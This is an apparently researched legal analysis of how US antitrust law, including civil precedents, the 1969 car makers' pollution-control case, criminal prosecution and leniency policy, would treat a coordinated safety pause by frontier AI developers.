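Rivals often cooperate lawfully on safety by writing product standards. The case that best explains why this is lawful involved abuse of that process. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 it considered approving plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Steel conduit makers and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, paid over $100,000 in expenses, and directed the voters by walkie-talkie. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

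Scientists had reason to fear that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a fire. The jury found that the country's largest maker of steel conduit had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but still held the company liable and awarded $3.8 million, before trebling. The trial judge threw out the verdict, reasoning that the company was in effect lobbying, and an appeals court reversed him. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court agreed that the company had no antitrust immunity.

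The Court noted that any agreement on a standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or sell some products. Without laying down full rules, it said a standard can still have large benefits for competition if it rests on "objective expert judgments" and the procedure keeps members with a financial stake from biasing the result. Because of these potential benefits, most lower courts judge product standards under the rule of reason.

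This seems to be the most useful precedent for AI developers. Independent experts might decide, for example, that no company should release a model that can help design a biological weapon until it has certain safeguards. One antitrust specialist polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought a standard-setting organisation might be enough to deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse to set anticompetitive standards.

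A pause would go beyond the precedent in two ways. A company that meets a standard can start selling even if its rivals have failed, but under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, one developer's failed test stops the others' work on similar models. The Supreme Court also noted that judges scrutinize joint efforts to enforce a standard more closely than the standard itself, so they would look most closely at penalties for breaking the pause. It would also be hard to find experts who understand frontier models and have no stake in a company that makes them.

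In the other helpful ruling, *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, the Court declined to apply the per se rule to the NCAA's limits on televised football but still struck them down under the rule of reason, because they raised prices and kept games off the air that viewers wanted to see. The NCAA argued that the limits protected ticket sales at stadiums. The Court relied on the engineers' case to reject that argument, because the NCAA was assuming that live games could not survive competition from television. If AI developers also avoided the per se rule, they would still have to show that the pause itself was necessary, and not merely some common rules.

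### Safety restated as a benefit to competition

Judges count only benefits to competition, so defence lawyers would try to present safety as one. Dentists in California did this more successfully than those in Indiana. Their association had about 19,000 members, roughly three-quarters of the state's practising dentists, according to the law firm Wiggin. It restricted advertisements about discounts and quality, and said that this protected patients from deceptive claims. In *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the FTC and the Ninth Circuit had condemned the rules too quickly, because patients find it hard to judge dentists' claims and limits on advertising might help them choose. The Ninth Circuit later ordered the FTC to dismiss the case.

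An AI developer could make a similar argument about trust. A hospital that cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one may buy neither, and one company's accident may scare away every company's customers, so common safety rules could enlarge the market. The AMA also argued that its boycott told patients which practitioners they could trust, but the argument failed because the AMA's economist had neither conducted nor read any study of the supposed effect. Developers would need evidence such as surveys or lost contracts to show that fear was reducing sales, and a company whose sales were growing fast might struggle to find it. Even with good evidence, the trust argument supports shared tests and honest labels better than it supports withholding a model that has passed the tests.

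A short halt tied to a real joint project might fare better in court. The Supreme Court traced the rule of reason to an English case of 1711, in which the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer for a limited time and in a limited area. The promise was lawful because buyers would not pay much for a bakery without one. Similarly, developers jointly building a test for a dangerous ability might agree not to release models with that ability until the test was ready. They would have to show that the project needed the halt and that the halt lasted no longer than the project.

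Other safety arguments are hard to restate as claims that a pause would help competition. "Competition makes us cut corners" is the engineers' argument, and "customers will choose badly" is the Indiana dentists'. The claim that society needs time to adapt is not about competition. These are close to the reasons that the developers' leaders give in public. The statement that senior employees signed in July blamed competition for keeping them from slowing alone. That is a good reason to want a joint pause, but in court it would amount to arguing that competition is the problem. A judge might also be wary of a theory about customer trust that first appeared in a legal brief.

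### Catastrophic harm to outsiders

The best argument for treating AI differently is that competition for subscribers will do too little to protect everyone else. In the engineers' case, the Court assumed that buyers who can choose among sellers will get a good mix of price, quality and safety. But buyers mostly look after themselves, and a subscriber gets the whole benefit of a more capable chatbot while bearing only a tiny share of the risk that it helps someone make a pathogen. Felstead sees possible merit in the view that this makes frontier AI "different in kind". Another possible argument is that courts and licensing boards can punish a careless engineer after a building falls down, while a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody able to sue.

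The Supreme Court already considered harm to outsiders when it refused an exception for dangerous goods. People who cross a bridge are not usually the engineer's clients, and the Court mentioned harm "to the public at large." It even allowed for "occasional exceptions" to the benefits of competition, but held that the statute bars judges from looking for them. Judges are also badly placed to decide how fast AI should improve. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce specialist feared that accepting one benefit unrelated to competition would lead to accepting many others. European law leaves somewhat more room for public-interest aims, but American judges would have to make that room despite a line of cases that refers such arguments to Congress.

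Under current law, the reply is stronger. The developers' best answer is that Congress may act too late, but the trial lawyers lost on similar facts. Bar groups had complained about the low fees since 1975, a bill to raise them had failed, and the Court assumed that nothing would have changed without the boycott.

Safety might matter more in choosing a remedy than in deciding whether a pause was lawful. Under the Clayton Act, courts decide whether to grant private plaintiffs an injunction on ordinary equitable principles, which include the public interest, so a judge could find a pause unlawful and still hesitate to end it immediately. Judges have no such discretion over treble damages. Even if a court did enjoin the agreement, each developer could still choose on its own to stay paused.

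None of these rulings dealt with an agreement to hold back research. The Justice Department brought such a case against the car makers over pollution controls, but the parties settled before a court could rule.

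## The car makers' agreement on pollution controls and the suits it drew

On 10 January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, under Section 1. It accused them of agreeing since 1953 not to compete over pollution-control equipment. The case is probably the closest American precedent for an AI pause, because competitors allegedly agreed to delay a technology and were sued by the federal government, more than half the states, several cities, farmers and a company that the car makers had turned away.

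### The shared patents and the installation dates

In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a biochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found that sunlight turns unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides, which come largely from car exhaust, into ozone. According to Pop History Dig, a history website, Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wrote to Ford in February 1953 to ask what the company was doing about the pollution. Ford's staff replied that the vapours dissipated quickly and caused no air pollution problem. That year the car makers agreed to research the subject together, and on 1 July 1955 they signed a cross-licence that let each use the others' patents on pollution controls.

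The agreement also required the car makers to exchange all their technical data through a committee of the association. Judge Manuel Real of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California described a further understanding, reached through the association's engineers, in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). Under it, no company would publish its development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all the others agreed. Real added that the cross-licence was not illegal in itself. Competitors may often share patents lawfully, but here each company also had a veto over when the others could use the results.

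In August 1970, 15 states led by Washington described the alleged delays in their *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). The first concerned positive crankcase ventilation, which feeds gases that leak past the pistons back into the engine to burn. According to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the crankcase produced about a quarter of a car's pollution, and the device cost the buyer $5 to $10. General Motors already fitted it to 1961 cars for California. The states said the companies agreed in 1961 to keep it off cars sold elsewhere until the 1963 models, although they could have fitted it a year earlier and at least some were willing to. The states also alleged that the companies agreed in late 1962 to delay an improved version that California's regulators intended to require.

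The Justice Department also alleged that car executives had lied when they said exhaust controls were technologically impossible for all 1966 models. Under California law, new cars had to meet an exhaust standard once the state had certified two devices that could meet it. In June 1964 the state certified four, all from outside companies. In August the car makers announced that they would meet the standard for 1966 using their own systems.

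The states and cities that later sued alleged three motives for the agreement. Pollution controls would raise the price of a car without attracting buyers, the first company to perfect a device might win exclusive government contracts, and a working device might lead to laws requiring it. The companies denied wrongdoing and said they had been cooperating to solve the problem faster.

### A civil case instead of a prosecution

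S. Smith Griswold, who ran Los Angeles County's air pollution control, publicly raised the suspicion of collusion in a June 1964 speech, saying that the joint programme seemed to guarantee that no manufacturer would "break ranks" and start competing over pollution. Ralph Nader, then a young lawyer in Washington, urged the Justice Department to treat this as an antitrust violation. A grand jury in Los Angeles took evidence for eighteen months, but the department never obtained an indictment.

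The department's lawyers had wanted to bring criminal charges. A 1968 memorandum recommending them became public in 1971, when Congressman Phil Burton put it in the *Congressional Record*. Pop History Dig gives two reasons why their superiors preferred a civil suit. Four federal judges who might have heard the case strongly opposed criminal punishment for antitrust violations. The department also had a long-standing policy of reserving criminal prosecution for price fixing and other traditional, blatantly illegal conduct, and an agreement to delay technology was unfamiliar. The grand jury's foreman believed that the jurors would have indicted if the department had asked.

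In its civil suit, the government sought only an order against future collusion, not damages. Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government claimed to want. Lloyd Cutler, the association's lawyer, told the court he knew of no earlier case against an industry for exchanging technology to solve a public health problem. AI developers could make a similar argument for a pause. Cutler never had to defend his argument at trial because the government had already agreed to settle.

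### The 1969 consent decree

The department announced the settlement on 11 September 1969. The companies agreed to end their cooperative programme without admitting or paying anything. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the decree forbade them to share confidential emission technology or to present a united front to regulators.

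A revised decree, the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), shows more precisely which conduct worried the government. It allowed lawful joint research but barred the companies from agreeing "to delay installation of Devices" or otherwise restraining each other's decisions about dates. They could file joint statements with regulators but could not agree to withhold individual ones. They also had to license the patents from their 1955 pool royalty-free to anyone who asked, and give technical reports from the programme to the Environmental Protection Agency. These terms lasted another five years.

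Cities and states objected to the 1969 settlement because it made their own claims harder to win. Under the Clayton Act, if the government wins an antitrust case at trial, private plaintiffs can use the judgment as initial proof of a violation that the defendants must rebut. They can't use a consent decree entered before trial this way. New York, New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland, Los Angeles County, New York City, the American Civil Liberties Union and several others asked to join the case, nearly all so that they could claim treble damages. They wanted either a trial or a decree in which the companies admitted liability, but the companies said they would not sign such a decree.

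In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), Judge Jesse Curtis refused to let New York City and others intervene, and approved the settlement. He held that the government did not have to try a case merely to help private plaintiffs. The government was getting nearly everything it could have won, and it might lose at trial because its case rested on a "novel and unadjudicated theory". He also signed an agreed order that kept the grand jury's evidence at the Justice Department, where private plaintiffs could subpoena it if they showed good cause. New York City appealed, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision in March 1970.

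The decree is therefore weak evidence of how a court would judge a joint pause. Curtis never decided whether the companies had made the alleged agreement, or whether the per se rule or the rule of reason would apply to it. But the Justice Department, under a Democratic president and then a Republican one, treated an agreement to delay technology as a Section 1 violation, even though the companies called it cooperation on public health. No American court has tested that theory on a similar agreement, though the European Commission fined German car makers over one in 2021.

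### Who sued afterwards and who was turned away

Some 28 states and ten cities and counties brought their own cases, alongside private plaintiffs. In April 1970 a panel of federal judges gathered the damages suits in Los Angeles, where the relevant documents and witnesses were (Environmental Law Reporter, 1972). The 15 states led by Washington tried to file directly in the Supreme Court, which declined to hear their case in 1972.

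The car makers argued that none of these plaintiffs had a right to sue. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), the Ninth Circuit mostly agreed. The Clayton Act gives treble damages to anyone injured in "business or property" by an antitrust violation, and the court read those words as covering only commercial interests. The states and cities could not recover damages because they had claimed for damaged public property and the cost of dealing with smog. The same day, the court also ruled against ten Chicago aldermen who had sued on behalf of the city's residents.

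The farmers had a stronger claim because they alleged a commercial loss, that smog had cut their harvests. But the Ninth Circuit also required a plaintiff to have suffered the loss in the part of the economy where the defendants had suppressed competition. Here that was the market for pollution controls, which farmers neither made nor traded. The court wrote that the farmers were not the conspiracy's targets and "were not even on the firing range". The car makers conceded that an inventor or manufacturer of pollution controls would be a proper plaintiff.

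The ruling let all the plaintiffs continue to seek an injunction, for which the Clayton Act does not require an injury to business or property. The states wanted the car makers to fit pollution controls, free or at a reduced charge, to every car they had sold without them, and to repay owners who had already bought the equipment. The states also suggested improved public transport and computerised traffic control.

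Judge Real dismissed 34 cases in 1973. The plaintiffs had conceded that the 1969 decree had ended the agreement and that the car makers were now "competing like crazy" over pollution controls. Real assumed for the ruling that the companies had agreed to delay installing available devices. He still thought the plaintiffs were trying to "squeeze a nuisance body into an antitrust form", since smog came from selling and driving cars, and nobody claimed that the companies had stopped competing to sell them.

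The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissals in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). It held that a private injunction must serve an antitrust purpose, such as ending a violation, taking away its benefits or restoring competition. The violation had ended, competition had returned, and the states admitted that the remaining harm was environmental. Repaying car owners would compensate them for past losses. That belonged in a damages claim, and the states had already lost theirs.

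AMF, an industrial manufacturer, had a much better claim. It had developed an afterburner called the Smog Burner, which burned exhaust gases a second time before they left the car. The prototype was one of the four devices California approved in June 1964. AMF alleged that the car makers then jointly refused to buy the device, while they said that each had decided alone. By December AMF was cutting the project's staff.

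AMF lost in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1979) because it had sued too late. A private plaintiff has four years to sue, but that period is suspended while a government case over the same conduct is pending and for one year afterwards. AMF filed in October 1970, just within that extra year, so it could sue over injuries since 10 January 1965. The Ninth Circuit held that all four car makers had finally rejected the device by the end of 1964. It compared AMF to a theatregoer turned away from a sold-out show at eight o'clock, who is excluded then and not when the performance ends. The court never decided whether the companies had conspired against AMF.

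### The car makers' agreement beside an AI pause

The car makers delayed equipment that protected the public from their product, while AI developers would delay the product itself to protect the public. That difference might well sway a prosecutor or a jury, but it matters less to the legal theory. The government charged in 1969 that rivals had stopped competing over technology, and after the engineers' case a judge would be unlikely to excuse that on the ground that less competition was safer. The 1982 decree's ban on agreed dates would cover a joint pause if "release" replaced "installation".

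A pause could also delay safety work itself. If several laboratories agreed to resume on the same day and one found a good safeguard early, it would have to keep a safer model off the market until the others were ready, like the car makers who were allegedly willing to fit the crankcase device a year sooner. Under Alaga and Schuett's proposal, developers would also hold back related research, and research that makes a model more capable may be hard to separate from research that makes it easier to control. Developers could reduce this problem by letting each company resume when it met the safety threshold.

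Sharing test methods, or even patents on safeguards, need not be illegal, and both Judge Real and the 1982 decree distinguished joint research from agreed delay. The cross-licence suggests that developers run into trouble when they also need each other's consent to use the results they share. Informal encouragement from officials might not help them much. According to Time, the federal government had encouraged the car makers to work together on pollution before it sued them for the way they did it.

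AI subscribers are better placed than most of the car plaintiffs because they pay the defendants for the product that a pause would delay. The Ninth Circuit's narrow reading of "business or property" would not stop them, since the Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that consumers who overpay are injured in their property. They could also argue more easily that competition would have given them something better. Car buyers had little reason to pay for cleaner air that everyone would share, so it is unclear how soon competition alone would have introduced the devices. AI companies, by contrast, compete openly on their models' capabilities, and customers pay for them. A patient who might have benefited from a drug discovered with a delayed model would be in roughly the farmers' position.

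The closest equivalent to AMF would be a small company selling a safeguard or testing tool that the developers jointly decide not to use. Like the security firms left out of Project Glasswing, it could allege a concerted refusal to deal, but it would have to sue promptly.

Private plaintiffs would probably gain little from an injunction if the developers ended their pact early. A court could stop a continuing pause, but the 1976 ruling makes it unlikely to order remedies for wider social harms. An order to release a particular model might count as restoring competition, though that would be an odd order if the model might be dangerous. An order to license patents or share test results, like the terms in the 1982 decree, seems more practical.

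More recently, the Justice Department investigated whether car companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to stricter controls. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW had promised California that they would meet tougher pollution and mileage standards than the Trump administration planned to require nationally. The department dropped the inquiry in early 2020, according to The Truth About Cars' *Gas War* (2020), which said the investigation looked like retaliation. Closing an inquiry sets no precedent, but AI developers that made separate commitments to a state could cite the example. It would be much less useful to developers that had made promises only to one another.

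## Criminal prosecutions and whether a pause resembles them

The car makers avoided an indictment partly because the Justice Department reserved prosecution for price fixing and other familiar offences. Its Antitrust Division still mostly follows that policy, which is the main reason to think executives who openly agreed on a pause would avoid prison. But prosecutors have recently tried to extend the criminal law to agreements between employers, and they won a conviction after a series of defeats.

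### Penalties and proof

An individual convicted under Section 1 can get up to ten years in prison. The maximum fine for a company is $100 million, which would be modest for a leading AI developer, but prosecutors can seek an alternative fine of twice the gain or loss from the crime. In 2012 a judge fined AU Optronics, a Taiwanese maker of flat screens, $500 million for its part in a price-fixing cartel, after a jury found that the cartel had gained at least that much. The Ninth Circuit upheld the fine, counting the gains of every cartel member.

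Prosecutors have to prove the gain or loss to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, which would be hard for a pause. Developers might well lose money by pausing, since they would have fewer new products to sell. Prosecutors could try to count the training costs developers saved, or what customers lost by waiting for a better model, but jurors would have to be nearly certain about the value of an unfinished product.

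The government has five years from the end of a conspiracy to bring charges. If developers agreed on a pause in 2027 and lifted it in the summer of 2028, the government could indict them until the summer of 2033. The decision to prosecute could therefore fall to the administration that takes office in January 2029.

The prosecution must also prove intent. In *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard makers had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering particular customers. The trial judge told jurors that the law presumed the defendants had intended any effect the calls had on prices. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because it feared that the threat of prison would deter executives from useful conduct that was close to the legal line. It held that the government must prove intent, but can do so by showing that the defendants knew the probable consequences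 of their conduct, even if they did not want to harm competition.

This gives AI executives little protection. Anyone who agrees to a slowdown knows that customers will have to wait longer for better models. For agreements that are illegal per se, appeals courts generally ask only whether the defendant knowingly joined. Daniel Glad made a related point in *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech he gave as acting head of the Division's criminal enforcement. He said a lawyer's approval is no defence, because the government has to prove that the conduct was intentional but not that the defendant knew it was a crime.

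### What the Division prosecutes

The U.S. Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* reports 27 criminal cases in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The Antitrust Division charged 29 people and five companies. Courts imposed 13 prison sentences, up from five the year before. *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote*, a March 2026 speech, reports that the total number of days in prison rose by more than 1,200 per cent, though a few long sentences can produce such a jump when there were only five sentences the year before.

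Fines, however, have fallen. The Division obtained a little over $6 million in criminal fines and restitution in 2025. In 2014, criminal penalties reached $1.861 billion, then a record, as the competition-law publisher CPI reported. Most of the 2014 money came from international cartels of large manufacturers. The recent convictions the Division publicizes come from asphalt paving in Michigan, roofing in Florida, school sports equipment, fuel for the Navy and auctions of used cars. Nearly half of its open investigations concern public contracts.

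Glad listed price fixing, market allocation and bid rigging as agreements to which the criminal law applies. He did not mention output restrictions, but he was discussing pricing software, so the omission is weak evidence that the Division would tolerate them.

Prosecutors have brought criminal cases over limits on output, usually when the limits were part of a scheme to raise prices. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the criminal convictions of oil companies that had bought surplus petrol, even though the companies said that federal officials had known of the buying and accepted it. In 1957 lobster fishermen in Maine kept their boats tied up to hold out for a minimum price. A jury convicted their association the following year, though the judge imposed a light penalty.

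The lysine cartel is the closest match to a carefully built pause. In the early 1990s Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American agricultural company, joined Japanese and Korean producers in fixing the price of lysine, an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed. To stop members from cheating, the producers also gave each company a yearly sales volume. They reported their sales to one another, and a company that sold more than its share was supposed to buy lysine from one that had sold less than its share. An ADM executive, Mark Whitacre, secretly recorded the meetings for the FBI. ADM pleaded guilty in 1996 and paid $100 million for its part in this cartel and another in citric acid. A jury convicted Whitacre and two other executives in 1998. On appeal, the other two argued that the per se rule should not cover the volume agreement, but the Seventh Circuit disagreed in *United States v.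 Andreas* (2000).

A pause with verified limits on training would resemble the lysine quotas in form, including the reports between competitors. Its purpose would be different, since the quotas existed to keep a price up. In all three prosecutions, the defendants wanted to raise or protect a price, and it is hard to find an American prosecution over an output limit in which they did not.

### The attempt to prosecute employers

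The government used to bring only civil cases against employers that agreed on pay or hiring. In 2016 the Division and the FTC warned that "naked" agreements to fix wages, or not to poach each other's staff, were illegal per se and could be prosecuted as crimes, as Steptoe's *The Gavel Finally Falls* recounts. The first indictment came in 2020. These prosecutions are the best available evidence of how judges and juries treat a new criminal theory.

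Judges mostly accepted that wage fixing could be prosecuted as price fixing. In Texas, prosecutors accused Neeraj Jindal, who owned a company that supplied physical therapists, of agreeing with competitors to cut therapists' pay. Jindal said he had no fair warning because the government had never prosecuted anybody for fixing wages. The judge let the case go to trial, reasoning that a wage is the price of labour and that price fixing had long been a crime.

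Juries were harder to persuade. In April 2022 the Texas jury acquitted Jindal of the antitrust charge and convicted him only of obstructing an FTC investigation. A day later a jury in Denver acquitted DaVita, a dialysis company, and its former chief executive of agreeing with other companies not to poach senior staff. The judge had told jurors that they could convict only if the defendants had intended the agreement to end meaningful competition for those employees. A jury in Maine acquitted four managers of home-care agencies in March 2023. The next month a judge in Connecticut acquitted six people in a case about aerospace engineers without letting the jury decide, because the alleged no-poaching agreement had so many exceptions that it did not really divide the market.

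The Division finally won at trial in April 2025, when a Nevada jury convicted Eduardo Lopez, who ran a home-nursing business in Las Vegas, of fixing nurses' wages with competing agencies. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Secures First Criminal Wage-Fixing Conviction in Home Health Care Staffing Case* (2025) reports that the jury also found he had sold his agency without telling the buyer about the antitrust investigation. Weil's *From Capped Pay to Locked Away* reports that he received 40 months in prison and a $550,000 fine. That sentence also covered five counts of wire fraud, so he would have received a lighter one for wage fixing alone.

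Lopez appealed, and in March 2026 the Ninth Circuit denied him bail during the appeal (Koenig 2026, *9th Circ. Denies Bail Pending Nurse Wage-Fixing Appeal*). The panel ruled summarily, so the denial is little indication of his chances. The government defended the conviction in July (Woodward, Glad and colleagues 2026, *Answering Brief for the United States*). The Ninth Circuit's decision on the appeal will bind the federal courts in California, where prosecutors would probably bring a case against AI developers.

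The Division took nearly nine years to go from its warning to a conviction at trial, even though its theory only extended price fixing to a different kind of price. A pause resembles the familiar offences even less. If the judge gave an instruction like the one in Denver, the developers could tell jurors why they had paused, and the prosecution would have to show that they meant to end competition. Even an ordinary theory can fail if jurors doubt that the defendants made an agreement. The Division tried a group of chicken-industry executives in Denver three times for price fixing, with evidence that included calls and texts between competitors. Two juries could not agree, and the third acquitted the five remaining defendants in July 2022.

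### What officials said about AI companies in 2026

In early 2026 the administration was reluctant to use antitrust law against AI developers. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reported that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in March that enforcers should be wary of intervening. He said at least five frontier laboratories kept overtaking one another on benchmarks and called this "a blessing". A joint pause would suspend the rivalry he gave as his reason for leaving the industry alone. That same week, MLex (2026) reported, David Lawrence, the Division's policy director, said in a personal capacity that American enforcers had probably waited too long to act in the previous internet era. His examples were mostly about large companies shutting out smaller ones.

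In April, Omeed Assefi, then the Division's acting head, spoke more directly about cooperation between AI companies. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quotes him as saying the government wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". Reporters had just revealed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Assefi would not comment on that project, but said the Division monitored such matters and was open to "creative solutions". He had also said that collaborations that help competition are "not only permissible but also encouraged", according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

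After Amodei's September essay, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. By October the administration was calling the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their lead from smaller rivals. An official who believes that is likely to doubt that a pause is about safety, but no official threatened prosecution in these remarks.

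The people who would decide whether to prosecute have also changed. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, a political appointee, took direct control of the Division in late June without a formal announcement. Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role* reports that he said in September it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials. The Division may therefore be more or less willing to prosecute than the habits of career prosecutors would suggest.

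### How likely an indictment is

The Division's manual lists reasons not to prosecute even an apparent per se violation. The law may be unsettled, the issues may be truly novel, past enforcement decisions may have confused people, or it may be clear that the people involved did not appreciate the consequences of their actions.

AI developers could rely on the first two. Antitrust specialists disagree about whether the per se rule would cover a joint pause, and no court has decided. The Division and the FTC also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and Assefi later said that replacing them was key to giving businesses certainty. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill that would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Fair notice is a better argument to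 make to prosecutors than to a judge, because the Supreme Court held in 1913 that the Sherman Act is clear enough to support criminal charges, and Jindal's similar argument failed.

Pausing openly would also help the defendants. Secrecy is not part of the offence, but prosecutors use it to show that defendants knew they were doing wrong, and in March Glad described the crime as competitors who "secretly agree" not to compete. Executives who announced their pause would also be unlikely to face the fraud and obstruction charges that led to convictions for Lopez and Jindal. A judge who applied the per se rule could exclude most of the safety evidence from the trial, but jurors would still know roughly why AI companies had paused, and one sympathetic juror could prevent a conviction.

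The developers could not easily claim that they had failed to appreciate the consequences, because Amodei publicly asked for a waiver. That request may show caution in a civil case, but in a criminal case it removes one of the manual's reasons for leniency. A good cause might not persuade the Division to be lenient either. Mondaq's *Conspiracy Theories Newsletter 2026 Edition* (2026), written for defence lawyers, says the Division is exploring new theories about AI and about companies' environmental and social commitments. The Division has also filed a statement in *Texas v. BlackRock*, in which states accuse asset managers of pressing coal companies to cut output for the sake of the climate. The U.S. Department of Justice explains that the Division's statements in this and similar cases discussed how adopting a common plan can count as acting together.

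The Division has revived old powers before. In fiscal year 2024 it won its first criminal conviction for conspiracy to monopolise since the 1970s. But prosecuting a pause would take experienced trial lawyers, and Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* suggests the Division has lost many of them.

An indictment over the September statements therefore looks very unlikely, since prosecutors would struggle to prove that the companies agreed to anything. A written pause announced in public would carry more risk of prosecution, mainly from a later administration, but a civil suit would still be much more likely than a criminal case. The risk of prosecution would be serious if the companies added private terms that had little to do with safety. For example, if they promised to hold subscription prices steady during the pause, the Division could bring an ordinary price-fixing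 case without challenging the pause itself.

### Civil suits and the effect of a conviction

The Division usually brings civil rather than criminal cases against competitors who work together in public, as it did against American Airlines and JetBlue. In 2020 the two airlines announced an alliance in which they coordinated schedules and shared revenue on routes from Boston and New York. The Division sued in 2021, won after a month-long trial and got an order ending the alliance. The First Circuit affirmed, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Nobody paid a fine or went to prison, but passengers sued for damages.

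In a civil case, the government needs to show only that a violation is more likely than not, and the usual remedy is an injunction. It can also claim triple damages on its own purchases, which could matter if federal agencies pay for AI models. Most companies settle by accepting a consent decree. Since 1974, the Justice Department has had to publish a proposed decree, take public comments for 60 days and persuade a judge that the terms serve the public interest.

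The Division's recent decree with RealPage suggests what it might demand of AI developers. RealPage sold software that used landlords' private data to recommend rents. Under the November 2025 settlement, Glad explained, the company may use only rental data at least 12 months old, may not report rents for areas smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. The decree did not ban the software. A similar decree for AI could let developers share safety test results but forbid them to exchange training schedules or release dates. The Division has also sued Agri Stats, which it says meat processors used to set output as well as prices. Breaking a decree can lead to contempt proceedings, and the Division is in court with two poultry processors that it accuses of violating a decree on wage data.

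An early consent decree would give private plaintiffs no proof of a violation, as in the car makers' case, so developers would have a strong reason to settle. A conviction would count as initial proof of every issue it necessarily decided, and a judge might bar the company from disputing those issues again. Courts treat a guilty plea the same way, but not a plea of no contest, in which the defendant accepts punishment without admitting guilt. Since 1980 the Clayton Act has made clear that plaintiffs can rely on the ordinary rules against relitigating decided questions.

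A conviction would give the subscribers suing Anthropic and the other developers proof of an agreement, the element they find hardest to prove. They would still have to show that the agreement harmed them and by how much. A prosecution might delay their suit, because the government often asks judges to postpone document requests and depositions until the criminal trial is over.

An acquittal would not decide civil suits in the developers' favor, because a jury can doubt that a crime was committed without finding that there was no agreement. Several chicken companies paid large settlements to buyers even though no jury convicted the industry's executives.

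## Leniency, whistleblower rewards and the incentive to report a pause

Prosecutors and private plaintiffs can most easily prove a secret agreement when one of the companies involved tells them about it. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division encourages this through leniency, a policy of not prosecuting the first participant to report a cartel. Leniency gives cartel members a reason to distrust one another, and it might do the same for AI developers in a pause, but only if the Division regards the pause as a crime.

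### Open pauses and secret terms

The Justice Department's manual chapter on criminal antitrust enforcement, *7-3.000*, limits leniency to those who report their part in a "criminal conspiracy". If the Antitrust Division treated a pause as a civil matter, there would be no criminal prosecution for leniency to prevent.

Publicizing the pause would also make leniency harder to get. The most generous kind is available only if the Division has not heard about the conduct from any other source, so publishing the pause would rule it out immediately. A less generous kind remains available after that, but only until the Division has enough evidence to convict the applicant. A signed, published contract would give the Division most of that evidence.

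Since 2022, a company seeking leniency must also report promptly after discovering the conduct, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers*. Discovery occurs when the company's board or lawyers first learn of the conduct. In an ordinary cartel, sales managers often hide the arrangement from both, so the company may not discover it until years later. But a board would approve a pause and lawyers would draft it, so the company would know about it before anybody signed. A developer that waited six months to report would have trouble showing that it reported promptly.

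The applicant must confess to wrongdoing as a company, so a developer that had publicly called a pause necessary for safety would have to tell prosecutors the pause was a crime. The policy also excludes any company that coerced others or was clearly the leader or originator. Anthropic would be the most likely to be excluded, since the subscribers say the pact began with Amodei's offer. The Division has in the past interpreted this exclusion as applying only to a single ringleader.

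Secret terms could change this. During a pause, each developer would have researchers with less to do, and its rivals would want to hire them. The developers might secretly agree not to recruit one another's staff, to hold subscription prices steady or to take turns bidding for government contracts. A company that reported such a deal would give prosecutors new information about conduct they already treat as criminal.

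Verifying a pause could also lead developers to agree on prices. An inspector's report might reveal that a rival's next model is eight months away, which would help a developer decide how much it can charge until then. A company that raises its own price after reading the report has not necessarily made a new agreement, but two companies that discuss prices in light of it probably have. The subscribers have not alleged any such side deals.

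### How a company applies

A lawyer normally begins by asking the Division for a marker, which holds the client's place in line. The lawyer has to name the client, identify the product or industry, describe the conduct in general terms and report that the client has found some evidence of a criminal violation. While the marker lasts, nobody else can get one for the same conspiracy, and the client uses the time to investigate its own conduct.

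When the company has handed over enough information, the Division issues a conditional leniency letter. The final letter normally comes after the investigation and any prosecutions of the other members, which can take years. Until then, the company risks losing leniency. In 2004 the Division withdrew leniency from Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company that had reported a cartel, because it believed the company had kept colluding after discovering the cartel. A judge dismissed the resulting indictment in 2007.

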